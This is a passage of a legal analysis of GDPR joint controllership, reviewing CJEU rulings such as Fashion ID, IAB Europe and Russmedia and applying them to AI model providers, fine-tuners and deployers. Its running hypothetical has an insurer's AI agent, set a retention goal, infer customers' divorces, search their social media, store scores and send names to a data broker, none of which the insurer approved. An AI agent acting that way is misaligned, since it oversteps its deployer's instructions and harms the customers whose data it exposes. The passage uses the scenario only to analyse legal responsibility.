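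In the CJEU's *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), the Jehovah's Witnesses community argued that its preachers' notes were not its own. It said that it required nobody to take them and did not know what they contained or which preachers had written them. But according to the facts set out in the judgment, the community did a good deal to organise the preaching. It drew maps to divide areas among the preachers, kept records of the preachers and of the publications they distributed, and printed guidelines on note-taking in at least one of its magazines. It had also supplied forms, but stopped when the data protection supervisor recommended it. Its congregations kept a list of people who wanted no more visits. A court in Helsinki found that the community was not a controller. On appeal, Finland's Supreme Administrative Court asked the CJEU whether a controller must have taken some specific step, such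 as giving written instructions.

The CJEU held that it did not, and gave a formula that it has repeated since. A person or body may be a controller if it "exerts influence over the processing of personal data, for his own purposes", and as a result takes part in determining the purposes and means. The community met this description, subject to the Finnish court's checks. The notes served its own objective of spreading its faith. It knew "on a general level" that preachers were collecting data for that purpose, and it organised, coordinated and encouraged their preaching. It did not need access to the notes to be a controller.

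The Court reached this result while accepting that the preachers decided which data to collect, when to collect them and how to use them afterwards. Most of those choices concern what the EDPB calls essential means, so an organisation can be a joint controller even when other people make almost all the detailed decisions.

C's position is similar to the community's. C set an agent to work towards C's own aim, knew in general terms that the work would involve customers' data, and left the details open. But the cases differ in two ways. First, the community knew that its members were taking notes on people's beliefs and families, whereas C knew only that the agent would use customer records somehow, and the Court did not say how specific such knowledge must be. Second, each preacher was a person who could be a controller, and nobody in the proceedings disputed that the preachers were controllers,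 so the Court only had to decide whether the community had taken part in their decision. C's agent cannot be a controller, so C could be a joint controller only if A, B or the employee also qualified as a controller.

### Commissioning software that somebody else builds and releases

In March 2020, Lithuania's health minister told the country's National Public Health Centre (NVSC, its Lithuanian initials) to acquire a system for monitoring people exposed to Covid-19. Three days later, a person claiming to represent the NVSC emailed a company called ITSS to say that the centre had selected it to build an app. Other NVSC employees wrote to ITSS about the questions the app would ask. ITSS released the app in early April, and 3,802 people had used it by 26 May, entering data such as their names, addresses, phone numbers and coordinates.

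The NVSC never signed a contract for the app or bought it, and the Lithuanian court that heard the dispute noted that the NVSC had not authorised its release. The NVSC abandoned the purchase in June for lack of money. By then the data protection authority had begun an investigation, and it later fined the NVSC €12,000 and ITSS €3,000 as joint controllers. Each maintained that the other was the sole controller, and ITSS claimed to be a processor.

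In *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras prie Sveikatos apsaugos ministerijos* (2023), the CJEU found that, in principle, the NVSC had actually exerted influence for its own purposes. It had commissioned the app for its own objective of managing the pandemic, had envisaged that the app would process users' data, and had played an active part in adapting the questions to its needs.

The Court held that the NVSC could be a controller even though it had processed no data itself, had no contract, had not acquired the app and had not authorised its distribution. Nor did it matter that the NVSC "has not expressly agreed to the performance of specific operations". C might well raise a similar defence, since it never agreed to steps 2 to 5. However, the Court treated such agreement as unnecessary only for a body that had taken part in the decision in some other way. The NVSC's staff had helped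 to write the questions, so they knew roughly what the app would collect, whereas C left its agent to choose what to collect.

The NVSC would not be the controller of the processing that followed the app's release if it had expressly objected to the release beforehand, because ITSS would then not have been acting on its behalf. Silence would not be enough, and the NVSC did not ask ITSS to remove its name from the app until about six weeks after the release. The Court also gave little weight to the app's privacy policy, which named both bodies as controllers. The policy could count against the NVSC only if the NVSC had expressly or implicitly consented to being named.

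The Lithuanian court had also asked whether joint control requires the parties to coordinate deliberately. The CJEU answered that they can take part through a common decision or through "converging decisions", which must complement each other so that each has a tangible impact on the purposes and means. The parties need no formal arrangement. Article 26 does oblige joint controllers to agree on who will do what, but the Court treated that as a duty that follows from joint control, not a condition for it. Two companies therefore can't avoid joint control by failing to sign the agreement.

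Each joint controller must also independently meet the definition of a controller, which leaves open whether ITSS was one. The Lithuanian court noted that nobody had expected ITSS to pursue any aim except payment, which the EDPB does not count as a purpose of the processing. If the NVSC's request covered releasing the app, ITSS's claim to be a processor looks fairly strong. If ITSS released the app on its own initiative, the claim is weaker, because a processor that starts to determine purposes and means becomes a controller for that processing.

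Guild (2024), in *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, reads the judgment as the first in which the Grand Chamber, the large panel that hears the Court's most important cases, dealt with responsibility for AI tools, although the term "artificial intelligence" appears nowhere in it. That reading seems too broad, because the case concerned an app that asked its users prepared questions, and the Court had no reason to consider software that itself determines what information to collect. The judgment is more useful for showing that a customer can be the controller of what a piece of software does even though another company built it and put it into service.

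### Writing the rules that others follow

IAB Europe, an association for the digital advertising industry, was further from the data than the NVSC. When somebody opens a website with advertising space, an automated auction can sell the space while the page loads. Data brokers and advertising platforms bid for it based on the visitor's profile, often using a protocol called OpenRTB. They generally need the visitor's consent first, so IAB Europe wrote the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), a set of rules for recording visitors' choices. A pop-up collects the choices, and software encodes them in a line of characters, the TC String, which goes to the bidders so that they know what the visitor has accepted.

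In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 as a controller of these records. As the Court of Appeal of Brussels (2025) summarised it, the association's main defence was that it had no access to the data and that only other participants in the system could trace a TC String back to a person.

The CJEU ruled in March 2024 that this did not matter. ICLR's *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024) outlines its reasoning. The framework contained binding technical rules and detailed rules on how members were to store and pass on the consent data. IAB Europe therefore appeared to influence the processing for its own purposes, and to determine the purposes and means together with its members. Those purposes were commercial as well as legal, because the framework was supposed to promote the sale of advertising space by making the auctions comply with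 the GDPR. The law firm BCLP points out that IAB Europe could also exclude members it found were not complying, which strengthened its influence over what members did.

Inside Privacy objected that the Court had assumed IAB Europe could compel members to hand over identifying data, although it neither received such data nor had a right to them. This criticism mainly concerns the finding that the TC String was personal data for IAB Europe. It is less relevant to the finding on joint control, because the Court had already held in the fan page and preaching cases that a joint controller does not need access to the personal data.

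According to the Official Journal of the European Union's summary of *Case C-604/22, IAB Europe* (2024), the Court also held that the association's joint control does not automatically extend to what websites and other third parties later do with the preferences, such as targeting advertisements. Its control would extend that far only if IAB Europe had also influenced the purposes and means of the later processing.

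The case then returned to the Market Court, the part of the Brussels Court of Appeal that hears challenges to regulators' decisions. On 14 May 2025 the court annulled the authority's decision on procedural grounds, but decided the matter itself and confirmed the fine, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025). It found that IAB Europe was a joint controller for the processing of users' preferences within the framework, but rejected the authority's conclusion that the association was also a joint controller for processing entirely within OpenRTB. Hogan Lovells reads this as joint control solely for the TC String. The ruling covers version 2.0 of the framework, which IAB Europe has since replaced.

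IAB Europe was responsible for the part of the processing shaped by its rules for recording consent. Its interest in the auctions was not enough to make it responsible for them too, although its members made money from them and the framework existed to help the auctions continue.

### Publishing a stranger's data

In all these cases, the organisation at least knew what sort of processing its conduct would lead to. But *Russmedia* (December 2025) concerns a single item that the company had not seen and had no reason to want.

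On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian online marketplace, falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services. It included her telephone number and photographs used without her consent. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, notes that the marketplace's owner, Russmedia Digital, removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, but that other websites had already copied it. Agence Europe's *CJEU rules that an advertising website can be held responsible* reports that the woman sued and won at first instance, but lost on appeal because the court regarded Russmedia as a mere host that was not responsible for the content.

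Advocate General Maciej Szpunar had advised the CJEU that a marketplace is only a processor for the personal data in its users' advertisements. The Court disagreed and held that Russmedia was a controller together with the advertiser, even though Russmedia had not decided what the advertisement contained. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the principle covers marketplaces that process personal data in users' content for their own commercial purposes. The evidence of those purposes came largely from Russmedia's terms of use, in which it reserved the right to copy, modify and distribute what users posted, to pass it to partners, and to remove it without giving a reason. Because it claimed these rights, Russmedia was not publishing solely on the advertiser's behalf. It had also influenced the means, because it organised how advertisements appeared on the site and allowed people to post them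 anonymously.

According to the CJEU's *Data protection* (2025), the operator must therefore identify advertisements containing sensitive data before it publishes them, and check that the advertiser is the person shown or has that person's explicit consent. Taylor Wessing adds that marketplaces can't avoid these duties by relying on the EU rules that shield hosts from liability for their users' content.

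Russmedia and the anonymous advertiser had no common plan. The advertiser presumably wanted to harm or humiliate the woman, and Russmedia wanted traffic and fees. But the publication resulted from both Russmedia's decision to run an anonymous marketplace on those terms and the advertiser's decision to post. On this reading, an organisation can take part in determining the purposes and means of a particular operation through a general decision it made long before.

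This could matter a great deal for agents, whose deployers also make general decisions in advance and learn about particular operations afterwards, if at all. But the analogy is imperfect, because the advertiser was a human who had determined the content of the advertisement for their own purpose, whereas nobody had determined that C's agent should look for divorces.

Lawyers disagree about how widely the ruling applies. Woods (2025) reports that some say it reshapes the obligations of online operators, while others doubt that its points carry over to different situations. Fritz and Pfleger (2025) think the reasoning could apply to any platform that makes money by spreading users' content containing personal data. The ruling may not reach that far, because the advertisement concerned a woman's supposed sex life, which the GDPR specially protects, and Russmedia's terms claimed unusually broad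 rights over users' content. A host that claimed no rights over the content and earned nothing from circulating it would have a much better argument that it was acting only for its users.

### The conditions for joint control

Taken together, the judgments treat an organisation as a joint controller only if it influenced the processing for its own purposes and decided either in common with another party or in a way that converged with that party's decision. The table shows which facts the Court held to be sufficient, unnecessary or no defence.

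| Case | Influence | Own purpose | Unnecessary or no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Google Spain* (sole controller of its own search processing) | Designing and running the search engine | Offering a search service | Knowing which pages contained personal data; control over the original pages |
| *Wirtschaftsakademie* | Opening the page; choosing audience criteria | Promoting its courses | Access to personal data; a platform of its own |
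| *Jehovan todistajat* | Organising, coordinating and encouraging the preaching | Spreading its faith | Access to the notes; written instructions |
| *NVSC* | Commissioning the app; shaping its questions | Managing the pandemic | Processing any data itself; a contract; acquiring the app; agreeing to specific operations; a formal arrangement |
| *IAB Europe* | Binding rules on recording, storing and sharing consent | Promoting the trade in advertising space | Direct access to the data |
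| *Russmedia* | Setting the terms and format of publication | Commercial use of the advertisements | Deciding what the advertisement contained |

**Influence** has to be real, and in *NVSC* the Court asked whether the health centre "actually exerted" it. It can still be quite general, as when the religious community allocated streets to preachers without telling them what to write down. For each act the Court treated as influence, a different choice would probably have changed whose data somebody processed, which data, or what happened to them. Different questions would have led the Lithuanian app to collect different data, and different rules would have led IAB Europe's members to store and share consent records in another way.

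The requirement of an **own purpose** can be read in two ways. An organisation might meet it simply by making and selling a product, for its own purposes, that affects how its customers process data. Or the processing itself might have to serve the organisation's purposes. Company A, for example, trains its model to sell access to it, and the training influences what C's agent does with customers' data. That would satisfy the first reading but perhaps not the second, because A gains nothing in particular from knowing that one of C's customers is divorcing.

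The second reading fits the decided cases better. The education company wanted the audience statistics, the religious community benefited from better-prepared return visits, and the health centre needed to monitor people exposed to the virus. Russmedia reserved the right to exploit the advertisements themselves. This reading also fits the EDPB's position on payment. But no judgment has expressly rejected the first reading, and a claimant suing a model provider would argue for it.

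**Common or converging decisions** distinguish joint controllers from organisations that each control separate processing. The parties don't need the same purpose. Facebook wanted to improve its advertising while the education company wanted to know its audience, and the same tracking served both. The EDPB suggests asking whether the parties' contributions are inseparable, so that the processing would not be possible without both. If the broker in the insurer example later uses C's list of names for its own marketing, the broker is a controller of that use, but supplying the list would not by itself make C a joint controller.

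The CJEU did not find in any of these cases that the organisation before it had too little influence to be a controller at all. The limits come from asides, such as the one about ordinary users of a social network, and from rulings that exclude particular stages of the processing. The main example of such a ruling is *Fashion ID* (2019), which concerned a shop that embedded Facebook's "Like" button in its website. The minimum influence needed to be a controller therefore remains poorly defined, and most of the criticism concerns that minimum.

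### Whether almost everyone becomes a joint controller

SCL's *Door-to-door Preaching and Classification as a Data Controller* (2018), published the day after the Jehovah's Witnesses judgment, suggested that the Court was arguably supporting the "Oprah effect", in which everyone who so much as touches data becomes a controller. The name presumably refers to the episode in which Oprah Winfrey gave every member of her audience a car. The article conceded, however, that the Court's remarks were more nuanced.

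Michal Bobek, the Advocate General in *Fashion ID*, argued that if making processing possible is enough to make a website owner a joint controller, then the internet provider and the electricity company are joint controllers too. Bobek also doubted that such a rule would protect anyone, since making everybody responsible can mean that nobody is responsible in practice. In 2019 Christopher Millard and colleagues, the editors of the journal *International Data Privacy Law*, made a similar complaint in an editorial titled "At this rate, everyone will be a [joint] controller of personal data!"

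The Court held in *Wirtschaftsakademie* that joint responsibility does not have to be equal. It repeated in *Jehovan todistajat* that operators may be involved at different stages and to different degrees, so each one's level of responsibility depends on all the circumstances. An authority can therefore ask less of the company with the fan page than of Facebook. The Lithuanian fines are consistent with this, as the NVSC was fined four times as much as ITSS.

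This answers only part of the objection. It deals with how much blame an organisation should bear, but a joint controller also has a controller's ordinary duties for its part in the processing, such as informing people about it, and many of these have little to do with blame. A small business with a fan page can hardly explain Facebook's tracking to its visitors unless Facebook explains it to the business first. The Court also provided no scale for measuring degrees of responsibility, so an organisation cannot easily work out in advance how much the law requires of it. Bird & Bird's *CJEU’s Russmedia decision* raises the similar concern that checks before publication may be neither proportionate nor feasible for smaller businesses and platforms with large numbers of advertisements.

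Bobek's electricity company is an easier case. It has no use for the data and makes no choice that affects which data anybody processes, so it meets neither the influence requirement nor the purpose requirement, at least if the processing itself must serve the organisation's own ends. If influencing the processing while making money is enough, the objection is much stronger, and suppliers of general-purpose software would have good reason to worry. The breadth of the test therefore depends heavily on which of these the purpose requirement demands, and the Court has not directly decided that.

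There is also an argument for defining joint control broadly. Training slides from the EDPS, the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, describe how easily organisations can shift responsibility among themselves as providers and tracking tools multiply, until nobody takes it. The slides present the fan page ruling as an attempt to prevent this. Bobek feared that having too many controllers, rather than too few, would lead to the same result.

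In the insurer example, both fears seem reasonable. Under a narrow test, a customer might have nobody to complain to about the divorce inferences. Under a very broad one, the customer could write to A, B and C, but A could not delete a score stored in C's systems and might not know it exists.

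## Dividing responsibility step by step

A court can assess each processing operation separately and hold each company responsible only for the operations it helped to decide on. This is a middle course between leaving the customer with nobody to complain to and making A, B and C each answer for everything. The leading authority for this method is the CJEU's *Fashion ID* (2019).

### The shop and the Like button

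Fashion ID, a German online clothing retailer, put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. To load the button, each visitor's browser had to contact Facebook's server and send it some data about the visitor. Facebook received this data even if the visitor never clicked the button or had no Facebook account. Visitors apparently did not know this. A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sued Fashion ID for failing to inform visitors or get their consent. It won in part in 2016, and on appeal the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf referred the case to the CJEU.

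Fashion ID argued that it could not be a controller because it had no influence over what data the browser sent or what Facebook did with it. The Düsseldorf court also worried that a shop cannot tell visitors how Facebook will use their data, because the shop does not know. A duty to inform them would then in practice amount to a ban on embedding other companies' content.

Michal Bobek, the Advocate General who worried about making the electricity company a joint controller, argued in an opinion of December 2018 that control must relate to a particular operation, because the law defines processing as an "operation or set of operations". A company that helps to determine the purposes and means of one operation is a joint controller of that operation, but is not responsible for earlier or later ones that it had no power to determine. Bobek wanted responsibility to match actual power, and thought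 that no sensible reading of a law should impose duties that people cannot carry out. In 2010 the Article 29 Working Party had already suggested that a website carrying targeted advertising was responsible for the first stage, the transfer of visitors' IP addresses to the advertising network.

The CJEU adopted Bobek's approach. It found that Fashion ID could be a joint controller of two operations, collecting visitors' data and transmitting them to Facebook. The shop had helped to determine the means because it embedded the button knowing that it collected and sent data, and Facebook would not have received the data without it. Both companies had commercial purposes. Fashion ID wanted its goods to be more visible on Facebook, and in return Facebook could use the data for its own business. But the court said it seemed "at the outset, impossible" that Fashion ID determined the purposes and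 means of anything Facebook did afterwards.

This division also limited the shop's duties. The shop had to inform visitors when it collected their data, but only about the collection and transmission. If the processing required consent, the shop had to get it beforehand, because visiting its website triggered the processing and later consent would come too late to protect visitors. If the companies relied on legitimate interests instead, each needed its own interest in those two operations.

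A party that is not a controller under the GDPR for a later operation can still be liable under national civil law, which the CJEU left untouched. The Düsseldorf court had asked whether the shop might be liable under German law as a *Störer*, or "disrupter", even if it was not a controller. Since the shop was a controller, the CJEU did not answer that question.

### Where the Court has divided the chain

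In *IAB Europe*, the CJEU likewise held that the association's joint control of the recorded preferences did not automatically extend to what others later did with them. According to IAB Europe, the Belgian authority had held it jointly responsible for both stages. After the ruling, a regulator needs evidence about the later stage before it can extend a finding of joint responsibility to that stage.

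In both cases, the Court excluded only operations that other companies carried out for their own purposes. Facebook used the shop's data for its advertising business, and websites and advertising companies used the recorded preferences to target people. Neither case involved dividing responsibility for a series of operations that one organisation's system performed to achieve that organisation's own goal. Insurer C would be asking for such a division if it accepted responsibility for step 1 of its agent's run but disclaimed it for steps 2 to 4.

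### What gets lost between the operations

Dividing processing into small steps can hide its purpose. People send data for some further use, so we cannot describe the purpose of a transmission without mentioning what the recipient wants. In *Fashion ID*, the Court had to explain that purpose partly by Facebook's later commercial use, but it then held that the shop was not responsible for that use. The shop must therefore tell visitors that it sends data to Facebook, but it does not have to explain what Facebook will do with the data, which is probably what visitors most want to know.

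The problem is worse where consent is the legal basis. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law*, note that the case law connects consent to an operation, or a series of operations, "for precise purposes". People must also be able to work out easily what will happen if they consent. Someone told only about the transmission can hardly do that. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider it difficult, perhaps impossible, for companies to inform people properly in online advertising auctions, where data about one page view can reach many companies.

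According to LSTS's *Commentary on CJEU decision in Fashion ID on European Law Blog*, two months after the judgment René Mahieu and Joris van Hoboken questioned whether limiting responsibility in this way would help to protect people completely and effectively. In an article with Hadi Asghari before the judgment, they had criticised the CJEU for moving from a "macroscopic" to a "microscopic" view in the fan page case. The German courts had looked at Facebook's system as a whole and concluded that Facebook alone set its purposes. The CJEU looked at one operation inside that system, the production of audience statistics, and found that the education company had influenced it.

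The article shows that the microscopic view can increase the number of controllers, since a small contribution to a single operation may be enough to make someone a controller. It can also make responsibility depend on incidental design choices. Mahieu, van Hoboken and Asghari thought it unreasonable that the education company might have escaped responsibility if Facebook had not offered statistics, even though the page would have exposed its visitors to the same tracking. They preferred Advocate General Bot's simpler argument that anyone who makes another company's processing possible, and accepts how that company does it, takes part in the decision. They also complained that the Court had no framework for deciding which duties belong to which stage.

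*Fashion ID* partly answers the last complaint, because it sets out the shop's duties on consent and information. The article concedes that its preferred alternative would create even more controllers. That alternative would also bring back the problem Bobek raised, that people would have duties they have no power to perform. The criticism is a better argument against dividing the processing too finely than against dividing it at all.

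Under the EDPB's guidelines, a company can be a joint controller of some operations in a chain and not others, but operations that look separate at "micro-level" may form one set with a joint purpose at "macro-level". The legal definition of processing covers a set of operations as well as a single one, so an authority that groups operations follows the text as closely as one that separates them. There is no rule for when to group operations. One reasonable approach would be to group them when the same organisation benefits from all of them and the earlier ones are useful to it mainly because they lead to the later ones.

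### The five steps of the insurer's agent

The table applies the method to each step. "Made possible" refers only to facts and does not mean that a company determined anything.

| Operation | Who made it possible | Who benefits | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading contact histories | C, by connecting its records | C | *Digi*: a company reuses its own customers' data |
| 2. Inferring divorces | C, by giving access to the histories; A and B, through training | C | *Jehovan todistajat*: an organisation pursues an aim and leaves others to choose the data |
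| 3. Looking customers up on social media | C, by giving web access; the people who posted there | C | *Google Spain*: software gathers what others have published about a named person |
| 4. Storing a score | C, or whoever runs the agent's memory | C, in later runs | *NVSC*: software from another company records data for its customer's aim |
| 5. Sending names to the broker's agent | C, by allowing outside contact; the broker, by accepting requests | C and the broker | *Fashion ID*: one company sends data to another, and both gain |

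C appears in every row, both as a company that made the step possible and as one that benefits. None of the precedents fits completely. Step 2 has no equivalent of the preacher, a human who chose the data and could be a controller too. For step 3, the difference from *Google Spain* is that Google designed the software that did the searching, whereas C bought its agent. The case could therefore support a claim against the agent's designers as well as one against C.

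Step 5 suits the method best because the data pass from one organisation to another. If *Fashion ID* applies, C and the broker are joint controllers when C's agent sends the names and the broker's agent collects them, and the broker alone is the controller when it adds them to its own files. The main difference is that the shop in *Fashion ID* knew what the button did, whereas C did not know that its agent would contact a broker. *Russmedia* may still support treating C as a joint controller, since the marketplace in that case had not seen the advertisement it published. However, C's case involves no anonymous posting or harmful intent, and both were part of the specific combination of facts on which the reasoning in *Russmedia* rested, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR*.

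C's best argument under this method would be that it controlled only step 1, but the wording of *Fashion ID* makes this difficult. The Court excluded operations for which a company "does not determine either the purposes or the means", which most naturally means operations for which it determines neither. C can say that it did not choose to investigate marriages, but the investigation served a goal that C had set in writing. Steps 1 to 4 also look like a single set of operations, because C gains little from knowing about a divorce except as a way of predicting who will leave. The sending in step 5 belongs to the same set, since C's agent did it to get more data for the same task, but the broker's later use of the names does not.

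The method can also give responsibility to people with very little power. In a study of Google Assistant, van Mil and Quintais (2022) concluded that individual users will probably be joint controllers with Google and outside developers, at least for collecting and perhaps transmitting other people's data. A person who talks to a voice assistant while a friend is in the room could therefore be a joint controller of the recording with Google. Van Mil and Quintais question whether a framework with this result is desirable or suited to future technology.

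### A list that exists only afterwards

The Court could decide *Fashion ID* operation by operation because the operations were the same every time. Whenever somebody opened the page, the button made their browser send data to Facebook. The shop could have found this out before installing the button and described it in a notice that stayed accurate for every visitor.

An agent chooses its operations during the run. With the same goal and the same records, C's agent might look for divorces in one run and unresolved complaints in the next. The number of operations also depends on how finely we describe them, since step 3 alone includes searching, reading, deciding which profile belongs to which customer, and perhaps copying what the agent finds. Nobody can list all the operations until the run is over, and then only if someone kept a record.

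For some purposes, that is soon enough. Data protection authorities and courts nearly always decide who was a controller after the event, as in the Lithuanian app case, and the test depends on facts they can establish later. A customer who wants a copy of the score, its deletion or compensation doesn't need to know who the controller is until making the request. Some duties to inform can also wait. If C checked the record of the run promptly, it could still meet Article 14's one-month limit for telling customers what the agent took from social media.

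Other duties apply before the processing starts, and deciding roles afterwards can't fulfil them. The contact histories came from the customers themselves, so under Article 13(3) a controller that intends to use them for a new purpose must tell the customers about that purpose first. If C could avoid this duty by objecting that it never "intended" to investigate divorces, a company would owe its customers less information the less it knew about its own agent.

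The legal basis raises a similar problem. Nobody can obtain consent retrospectively. An authority could assess afterwards whether C's interest had been strong enough to justify the inference, but C could not rely on legitimate interests, because it had told nobody that it had an interest in knowing who was divorcing. In *Mousse* (2025), which concerned a French railway company that made customers state whether they were "Monsieur" or "Madame", the CJEU held that a company cannot rely on a legitimate interest unless it told customers about that interest when it collected their data. Deciding afterwards that C was the controller for step 2 would therefore mostly establish who had broken the law, without giving C a way to have complied.

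C could avoid this by listing limits instead of operations. It might decide in advance that the agent may read contact histories from the past year, may not draw conclusions about family life, must delete its notes after the run and may send nothing outside the company. These limits cover the essential means, and C could describe them in a privacy notice and choose a legal basis for everything within them. The GDPR already allows some grouping, since Article 35 lets a controller cover a set of similar operations with one impact assessment, the analysis required before high-risk processing. But the limits work only if the agent stays within them, and they rule out steps 2 to 5.

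An agent without such limits again raises the Düsseldorf court's worry that a duty to explain unknown processing would amount to a ban. The CJEU avoided that result by limiting the shop's duty to the two operations it could describe. That would not help C, because C's own agent carries out the operations C cannot describe in advance, using C's customers' data for C's own goal.

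## Whether model providers and fine-tuners set purposes

Companies A and B have a simpler defence than insurer C. They did not choose C's goal, and they may never have seen its customers' records. But both companies' training influenced which data the agent went looking for. Whether that makes either of them a controller depends on which processing we mean. A company that supplies a model can handle personal data in three situations:

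- **Training.** The company gathers material that contains personal data and builds the model from it.
- **Running the model for a customer**, which engineers call inference. The customer's data go in and the model's output comes back.
- **Reuse.** The company keeps what customers put in and uses it for its own ends, such as training the next model, looking for abuse or improving the product.

A is a controller for training and for most reuse. Running the model is where people disagree.

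### Training

A decided to build a model, chose the data and decided what the model should be able to do, so it determined both the purposes and the means. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a UK consultation paper from August 2024, treats a developer as the controller when it collects training data and builds a base model from them, because it alone makes those decisions. The ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, its December 2024 response to the consultation, records that developers accept being controllers for the development stage.

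Most of the people whose data A used for training have no connection to C, but the model can still contain their data when C uses it. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains that a model's parameters can retain personal data that someone may later be able to extract. The EDPB regards a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting such data or obtaining them through queries is insignificant. If A's model fails that test, C may be processing the data of people in A's training set whenever it runs the agent.

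The EDPB expects authorities to ask whether a company that deploys someone else's model checked that the developer had trained it lawfully. The deployer might ask the developer where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found an infringement. How much the deployer must check depends on the risks.

The opinion says that stages of development and deployment may be the same processing activity or different ones, and may involve successive or joint controllers. It also says that companies should settle their roles before the processing starts, and that authorities should assess those roles case by case.

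The opinion is more specific about the purpose of training. A developer may not know how others will use its model, but the EDPB expects it to give some detail, such as the type of model, its expected functions and whether the developer intends to sell it. A's stated purpose might be "to build a general-purpose model for sale to businesses". A claimant could argue that A therefore already has a purpose for the model's later use. But a purpose for making a tool is not automatically a purpose for each use of it, and I think the argument is a weak reading of the opinion, which mentions deployment only to make the purpose of training more precise.

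### Reuse of customers' data

If A keeps C's prompts, including the contact histories and the agent's list of divorcing customers, and trains its next model on them, A has a purpose of its own. In one of the ICO's worked examples, a developer that runs a model as a customer's processor may not also train on what people type into it, because later training is a different purpose and falls outside the customer's instructions. The customer would first have to agree to transfer the data, with each company acting as a separate controller. Article 28(10) of the GDPR leads to the same result.

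The ICO considers a developer that processes data for its own purposes to be a controller, even if its clients also benefit. It rejected some respondents' argument that, because the customer benefits, a developer could remain a processor when it uses the customer's data to improve its models.

Abuse monitoring is harder to classify. If A scans traffic for intrusions to keep C's service secure, it is doing what any processor has to do. But when A reads prompts to check whether C is breaking A's usage rules, it is hardly acting on C's instructions, so the purpose is A's, even if it is a sensible one.

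Suppliers often get their own role wrong. According to Burges Salmon's *ICO spotlight on Edtech*, most of the education technology providers in an ICO audit considered themselves processors for schools, but the ICO found that almost 70% were controllers for at least some of their processing. Like a supplier to an insurer, these companies handle a customer's records under a contract that may describe them as processors.

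Leading model providers treat business and consumer products differently. Under their late 2025 terms, OpenAI and Anthropic did not train on business customers' content by default, and their data processing agreements described them as the customer's processor. OpenAI generally kept content sent through its API for up to 30 days to check for abuse. In their consumer products, both companies could train on a person's conversations unless that person had opted out, and Anthropic could keep conversations used for training for up to five years. Both companies revise these terms often.

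The difference matters if C's employee pastes a customer's file into a personal account instead of the company's. Under the business terms, A would have promised not to train on the file, but under the consumer terms A could train on it for its own purposes and would be the controller of that use.

### Private messages that agents can reach

People connect agents to their email and messaging accounts, which gives providers a new source of data to reuse. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead EU regulator for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are there. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, disclosed that several companies had planned to train models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private message services. After what the DPC called extensive engagement,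 those companies committed not to train on private communications.

The DPC considers such training a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users, and says it does not comply with the GDPR. A non-user who writes to a friend probably does not know that the friend has connected an agent to the account, and has had no chance to refuse.

Several companies also committed not to train on specially protected data, such as health data. The DPC's position is less absolute, as it told the companies that they may not use such data for training unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Its discussions with them continue.

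The DPC did not name the companies. It obtained commitments rather than a formal decision, but promises further regulatory action where necessary. This resembles its usual supervision of new products. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which the regulator tries to influence a product's design before launch. This approach can stop a plan quickly, but it does not produce a reasoned ruling on roles that A, B or C could rely on.

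The statement also concerns only training. The commitments do not settle who is the controller when a person's agent reads a friend's message to draft a reply. It is also unclear whether they would cover C's contact histories, which are an insurer's business records and may not count as private communications, even where they contain customers' emails.

### The case for joint control when the model runs

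For training and reuse, the provider has an evident purpose of its own. When the model runs for C, the provider's purpose is harder to find. The argument that A is nonetheless a joint controller goes like this:

1. A's training and usage rules shape how the model handles personal data in every deployment.
2. C cannot override some of these choices and often cannot see them.
3. An organisation can exert enough influence through general rules, as IAB Europe did with its rules for recording consent, even if it never has access to the data.
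4. A exerts its influence for its own purposes, because it makes money from a model that businesses want to use.
5. A's decisions and C's complement each other. Without C's goal the agent would have had no reason to look for divorces, and with differently trained habits it might not have looked.
6. A and C therefore jointly determine the purposes and means of running the model.

The ICO has given the most official support to the first two premises. It lists decisions that a developer makes before any customer is involved, such as which training data and architecture to use, how to guard against risks and how to distribute the model. The ICO thinks these decisions can partly determine how a customer will process data. The effect is greatest with "closed-access" models, which customers use through the developer's service and cannot fundamentally modify. Customers may also lack the expertise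 or information to understand the choices behind the processing.

The ICO concluded that developers and customers will often share objectives and influence, so joint controllership is more likely than a controller-processor arrangement. It also urged developers to consider joint controllership when assessing their relationship with customers.

The evidence for that conclusion is stronger on means than on purposes. A developer's choice of training data can affect how a model analyses a contact history, but the ICO explains much less about why the developer shares the customer's reason for analysing it. One of the ICO's own examples suggests that the developer does not share it. The ICO says that a law firm using a language model to summarise documents has decided both the purpose and the context. The developer presumably wants the firm to be satisfied with the summaries, but it has no evident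 use for their contents.

The comparison with IAB Europe has a similar weakness. IAB Europe's rules covered one kind of record, which served the association's own trade. A's usage policy might forbid unlawful surveillance, but it would hardly specify which fields C should read in a customer's file.

The comparison works better where A has fixed something specific about C's data. Suppose A supplies the agent's memory and keeps every note for 90 days, with no option to shorten the period. A has decided how long the divorce score from step 4 is kept, and the retention period is one of the essential means. If A chose 90 days so that it could study how agents use their memory, it had its own purpose and looks much like IAB Europe. If the period is part of a standard product, A looks more like the EDPB's cloud storage provider, whose customer adopts the design by choosing the service.

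Treating A's fixed rules as a reason for joint control would also give providers a reason to remove protections, because most of those rules are prohibitions. A provider that stopped every agent from guessing people's sexual orientation would be closer to joint control than one that allowed it. This policy objection has limits, because IAB Europe's framework was also supposed to make its members comply with the law, and the CJEU still counted its rules as influence.

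### What the providers reply

Sixteen organisations and individuals responded to the ICO's consultation, a small sample of opinion. Five of the seven who used its survey agreed with the initial analysis. Most of the technology companies and trade bodies did not, mainly arguing that developers have too little influence over purposes or means at the deployment stage to be controllers, and are therefore processors.

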